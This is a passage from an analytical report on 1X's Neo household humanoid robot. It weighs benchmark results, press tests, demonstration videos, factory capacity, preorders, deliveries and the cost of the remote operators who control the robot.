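Wang and colleagues also ran 21 simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations of each. On average EVA succeeded 52% of the time and π0 46%. The averages hide enormous differences (successes out of 50):

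| Task | EVA | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Press a stapler | 49 | 31 |
| Put bread in a basket | 38 | 9 |
| Open a laptop | 25 | 43 |
| Hand a block from one arm to the other | 0 | 23 |
| Hand a microphone from one arm to the other | 8 | 49 |

EVA was better at pressing and placing things, while π0 was much better at both handovers. π0 had the advantage of a separate policy for each task, whereas EVA used one model for all 21. Still, EVA was trained on the same 50 demonstrations of a handover and learned almost nothing useful from them. In a handover, each gripper partly hides the object, and both must be in the right place at the same moment, so errors in depth or timing that wouldn't matter when pressing a stapler make the handover fail. Household chores often require similar coordination, such as holding a jar while unscrewing its lid.

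With the same demonstrations, the video method beat one VLA on the Panda arm and another on the two-armed robot, but lost badly on some simulated two-handed tasks. Which method makes better use of an operator's work seems to depend on the task, and there are too few experiments here to say exactly how.

Much of the other apparent disagreement comes from measuring different things. Studies of demonstration-based policies usually measure how dependably a robot does a task that people have taught it. In the *$\zeta_0$* trials, policies that had demonstrations of every task completed 80% to 93% of the single-stage tasks. The video studies test whether a robot can do something nobody has taught it, and the best result on a real robot here was 60 successes in 100 short attempts. The robots and tasks were different, so the gap of 20 to 33 points is only a rough indication of what demonstrations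 add. The same robot could produce both results, and 1X needs a robot that is dependable at taught tasks and can also do new ones.

The most promising results for dependability came from combining real and generated demonstrations. Starting with about ten real demonstrations per task, Jang and colleagues added generated ones and raised the GR1's average success rate on four tasks from 37% to 46.4%, and a small, cheap arm's average from 21% to 45.5%. In the touch experiments, one policy's success rate rose from 33% to 67% when the team added four times as much checked, generated data as real data. That improvement required no extra recordings from the operators, but it still depended on their first 25 to 50 demonstrations of each task.

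## What has been seen of Neo in tests, production and delivery

Few outsiders have watched Neo work. The best-known account is by Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal*, who tried the robot in October 2025, about eleven weeks before 1X announced the world-model update. A 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset controlled Neo during every task.

### The Wall Street Journal's test

Stern wrote, in a passage quoted by Daring Fireball, that Neo nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher, took two minutes to fold a shirt (a sweater, according to DroneXL) and twisted its arm trying to dance the Macarena. DroneXL also reports that, in the same test, Neo took over a minute to get a bottle of water from the refrigerator and five minutes to put three glasses and some dishes into the dishwasher. Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, adds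 that Neo sometimes falls over.

The operator knew what a folded shirt looks like and still needed two minutes, so the delay came from the robot's body, the headset and controllers, or the operator's lack of practice, not from weak AI. The world model may have an advantage over policies that imitate such recordings, because it also learns from videos of people, who fold shirts much faster.

In January, however, the world model needed 12 seconds of computing for every five seconds of movement. If Neo had made the same movements as in Stern's test, one clip at a time and without a single failure, the chores would have taken more than three times as long:

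| Chore | With an operator | Same movements at the world model's January speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a bottle of water | Over 1 minute | Over 3.4 minutes |
| Fold a shirt | 2 minutes | 6.8 minutes |
| Load three glasses and some dishes | 5 minutes | 17 minutes |

The near-fall at the dishwasher is a different kind of problem. An operator steers Neo's arms and chooses where it walks, but the robot's own software presumably keeps it upright. If so, neither putting an Expert in control nor improving the video model would fix the problem.

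Neo did not perform any of the tasks in the test autonomously, but that does not establish DroneXL's conclusion that it "couldn't perform a single task autonomously". 1X already had Redwood, which it said could retrieve objects and open doors, and nobody reported asking the operator to take off the headset and let Redwood control Neo.

Still, fetching items was among the few things 1X firmly promised Neo would do from the first day. If Neo could dependably bring a reporter water on its own, 1X would have had good reason to show it. An operator controlled the robot instead, which is some evidence that Redwood could not yet fetch items dependably, at least from behind a refrigerator door.

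A press test has a big advantage over a company's video because the reporter sees the failures and can ask who is in control. But Stern saw one robot attempt a handful of chores, which is too small a sample to estimate a success rate for the robot or the operator.

### Demonstrations since the update

Steven Novella, who expressed doubts about Neo on The NESS website (2025), writes that a robot can do a task autonomously, by following movements engineers programmed in advance, or under a person's remote control. A video of a robot watering a plant may look the same in all three cases, so Novella recommends asking every time which method was used.

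In July 2026, six months after the update, 1X released its most publicized demonstration of the year, footage of Neo's new hands screwing in a light bulb, building with Lego and picking grapes. Wired learned that 1X had used at least pre-programmed and remotely controlled movements to make it. 爱范儿 interpreted the footage as showing what the hands could do in theory, not Neo completing tasks from vision and spoken instructions.

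That is a fair way to demonstrate a hand. If a person can use Neo's fingers to pick a grape without crushing it, the fingers are good enough for picking grapes, and any later failure under software control is a problem with the software. Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"* quotes Børnich making a broader claim: "The robot can now do the things humans do with their hands, every day." The footage supports this if "can" means with a person or a script in control.

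In January 1X had advertised fully autonomous action from any prompt, but in July it still relied on people and scripts to show Neo at its most dexterous. The July footage is not evidence that the world model had failed, since 1X may not yet have retrained it for the new hands.

爱范儿 compared 1X unfavorably with Figure, an American competitor, which earlier in the year had shown its Figure 03 robot washing dishes while controlled by the company's own AI model. An autonomous demonstration is better evidence than a teleoperated one, but viewers usually don't know how many attempts the company filmed. A robot that succeeds only 20% of the time has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A video of that success shows that the robot can do the task, but a customer also needs to know how often it fails.

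By November, 1X's staff had used a detached Neo head to control a television. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, describes a video from Dar Sleeper of 1X in which someone asks the head, which the factory had rejected as defective, to pick a movie. It turns on the television, navigates the Apple TV menus and starts *The Lord of the Rings*. Koetsier credits AI alone for this, which is plausible, since software can operate a television without moving anything. For the same reason, the video is not evidence of whether Neo can do physical chores such as loading a dishwasher.

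It is unclear whether any independent reviewer has repeated Stern's chores since January. A reviewer could easily set up the test with the same bottle, shirt and dishes, and nobody wearing a headset. Even ten attempts at each chore would give better evidence of whether Neo will still need operators than another video of its hands, particularly if the reviewer counted how often someone had to step in.

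### The factory and the order book

On 30 April 2026, 1X announced full-scale production of Neo at a factory in Hayward, California. According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), the company set up the 58,000-square-foot site in three months and hired more than 200 people to work there. 1X makes many of Neo's parts itself, including the motors, batteries and tendons.

1X puts its initial capacity at up to 10,000 robots a year and plans to raise this to more than 100,000 by the end of 2027, a tenfold increase in about 20 months. One passage of the announcement gives the 10,000 figure for the Hayward factory alone, while another includes a second factory in San Carlos, which 1X expected to open later in 2026.

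Capacity is a rate, and it says little about how many robots exist. A factory that ran at 10,000 a year from the start of May would turn out about 6,700 by the end of December. Hayward was still working up to that rate, so the true number for 2026 is probably much lower. 1X gave one count of actual output, which was 17,000 motors since production began. It also described fitting motors to drive each of the 22 degrees of freedom in a hand. At one motor each, two hands need 44, so 17,000 motors would be enough for at most 386 robots, even with none left over for the arms and legs. (This assumes that the total includes the hand motors.)

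1X says that customers booked its production capacity for the next year, 10,000 Neos, within five days of the launch on 28 October 2025. Each customer had only reserved a robot with a refundable $200 deposit, although *1X begins production of NEO humanoids in California facility* (Oitzman, 2026) described the first year's production as sold out. Deposits on 10,000 robots come to $2 million, compared with $200 million at full price. 1X said it took preorders to find out how many people wanted a Neo and where they lived.

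The orders also can't reflect customers' judgment of the world model, since 1X had filled its first year's capacity more than two months before announcing that the model would control Neo. These customers signed up for a robot that came with remote operators. Their 10,000 reservations are not evidence that the update will reduce the operators' work faster than customers expected.

Some Neos will go to businesses instead of homes. 1X has agreed to supply companies owned by EQT, the investment group whose venture arm is one of 1X's backers. The factory announcement does not mention the agreement, so it is unclear whether those robots are included in the same 10,000. Their performance would also be weak evidence of how autonomously Neo can work in homes. If a company uses Neo to move the same bins between the same shelves, operators can demonstrate that one job until the robot does it reliably,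 and the robot does not have to handle unfamiliar objects as it would in a home.

An order from a buyer with ties to the seller is also weaker evidence of demand than an order from a stranger. Agility Robotics, a humanoid company that listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, has the same kind of customer as 1X. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), which describes Agility's accounts, reports a $300 million order for 1,000 robots from a single related party, with shipping due in 2027. Agility sold no robots in the first half of 2026, and its revenue for that period was $174,362.

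### Where the first robots went

1X sent the first Neos from Hayward to its own employees to speed up development and testing in homes. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* also reported that the robots were going to research and internal home testing before any customer received one.

Other Neos stayed in the factory. 1X says they collect data there and use the world model to learn practical jobs, such as stocking parts for the technicians and basic warehouse work. The company expected them to start doing site security and other longer tasks in the following months. This is an early, small version of the flywheel. 1X did not give success rates for the factory jobs or say how often a person had to take over.

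Starting with employees makes sense for training. An engineer at 1X will tolerate a Neo that drops a plate, and may even welcome a recording of it. But factories have wide aisles and standard bins, and the homes of a few hundred robotics workers near San Francisco are probably less varied than those of 10,000 customers across the United States. A low rate of operator help among employees might therefore not last in customers' homes.

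### Whether any customer has a Neo

As of early December 2026, no delivery to a paying customer had been confirmed. In April, 1X had promised to ship the first Neos in 2026 but warned that some buyers would wait longer. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gave the end of the year as the target for the first private deliveries. In July, The Next Web described Neo as available for preorder. On 3 November, Koetsier still called it "upcoming" and wrote that Børnich had promised robots in homes by the end of the year.

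The accounts that suggest earlier deliveries are weak. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors, wrote that 1X "has started initial consumer deployments". The profile is dated September 2025, a month before preorders opened, so it may refer to the home tests that Børnich had planned for that year. Computerra announced in an October 2026 headline that humanoids had finally reached people's apartments, but in its summary of the article it claimed only that Neo was on sale.

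1X may have delivered its first robots after 3 November. Delivering one Neo to one customer's home by 31 December would keep the promise as 1X worded it in April. The first owners would probably post videos. If these showed the app as well as the robot, viewers could see whether the owner had booked an Expert.

In January, 1X claimed that the update "significantly reduces" teleoperation. If no customer had a Neo, 1X had no Expert Mode sessions in customers' homes to reduce, so the claim must have been about training, tests with employees, or the future. Paying customers' homes would also have contributed nothing yet to the flywheel, nearly a year after 1X announced that the robots would teach themselves.

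When 1X publishes a delivery count, it won't show how much the robots are used. A Neo that works all day by itself will count the same as one that works for an hour a week under an operator's control or one that is never switched on. Nexithon Technologies quotes an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide last year but only a few thousand are working. Zhou thinks customers bought most of the others for entertainment. The count will set an upper limit on how many homes can supply data. It will also give the number of robots that might need help, which is one of the two figures needed to work out how many operators 1X must employ.

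### What 1X has disclosed about its operators

1X's main announcements don't show how much help each robot needs from remote operators. The January documents left out Expert Mode. The April factory announcement includes many figures, but not the number of operators, the share of chores or hours they handle, or how often they intervene per hour of work. It is unclear whether 1X has published such figures elsewhere.

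There was also no sign by July that Expert Mode itself had changed. The Next Web described it that month much as 1X had at launch.

A hypothetical example shows why the missing figures matter. Suppose 1X has 10,000 Neos in homes and each needs one operator-hour a day. That is 10,000 hours, or 1,250 eight-hour shifts, every day. If each operator works five days a week, 1X would need 1,750 operators to cover all seven days, before allowing for vacations and illness. That is more than eight times the 200 people it reported at Hayward. With 100,000 robots, it would need 17,500 operators.

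An hour of operator time a day is a plausible guess for a robot that can't do laundry by itself. At the pace of Stern's test, two minutes per shirt, an operator would need an hour to fold 30 items. But this would be very expensive for 1X. A customer paying $499 a month would use about 30 operator-hours, leaving $16.63 per hour to cover the operator, the headset, management and the robot. If the world model cut operator time to six minutes a day, the fee would come to $166 per operator-hour, and 125 shifts a day would be enough for 10,000 homes.

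The number of operators needed also depends on when customers want help. Spread evenly around the clock, 10,000 hours a day would keep about 417 operators busy at any moment. If customers asked for half of those hours between five and nine in the evening, 1X would need 1,250 operators at once. Advance booking can reduce this peak, because 1X can offer a customer eleven in the morning instead, and time zones help a little too.

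Booking does not help when Neo starts a chore alone and gets stuck halfway. Imagine that it needs a person for 10% of its working time, in short and unpredictable bursts. One operator could in principle look after ten robots. In practice two or more of the ten would need help at the same moment about 26% of the time, and somebody's Neo would have to wait, possibly with a glass in its hand. With five robots per operator this falls to about 8%, but 1X then needs twice as many operators. (Both figures assume that the robots get stuck independently of one another.)

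For this reason, a single number such as "operators handle 10% of the hours" would not be enough. It could describe a robot that does everything but the laundry, which an Expert does in one scheduled session a week, or a robot that needs help every few minutes. In the second case, 1X must keep someone on call whenever a Neo is working, and the owner never knows when someone might look through its cameras. The number of interventions per hour would distinguish the two cases.
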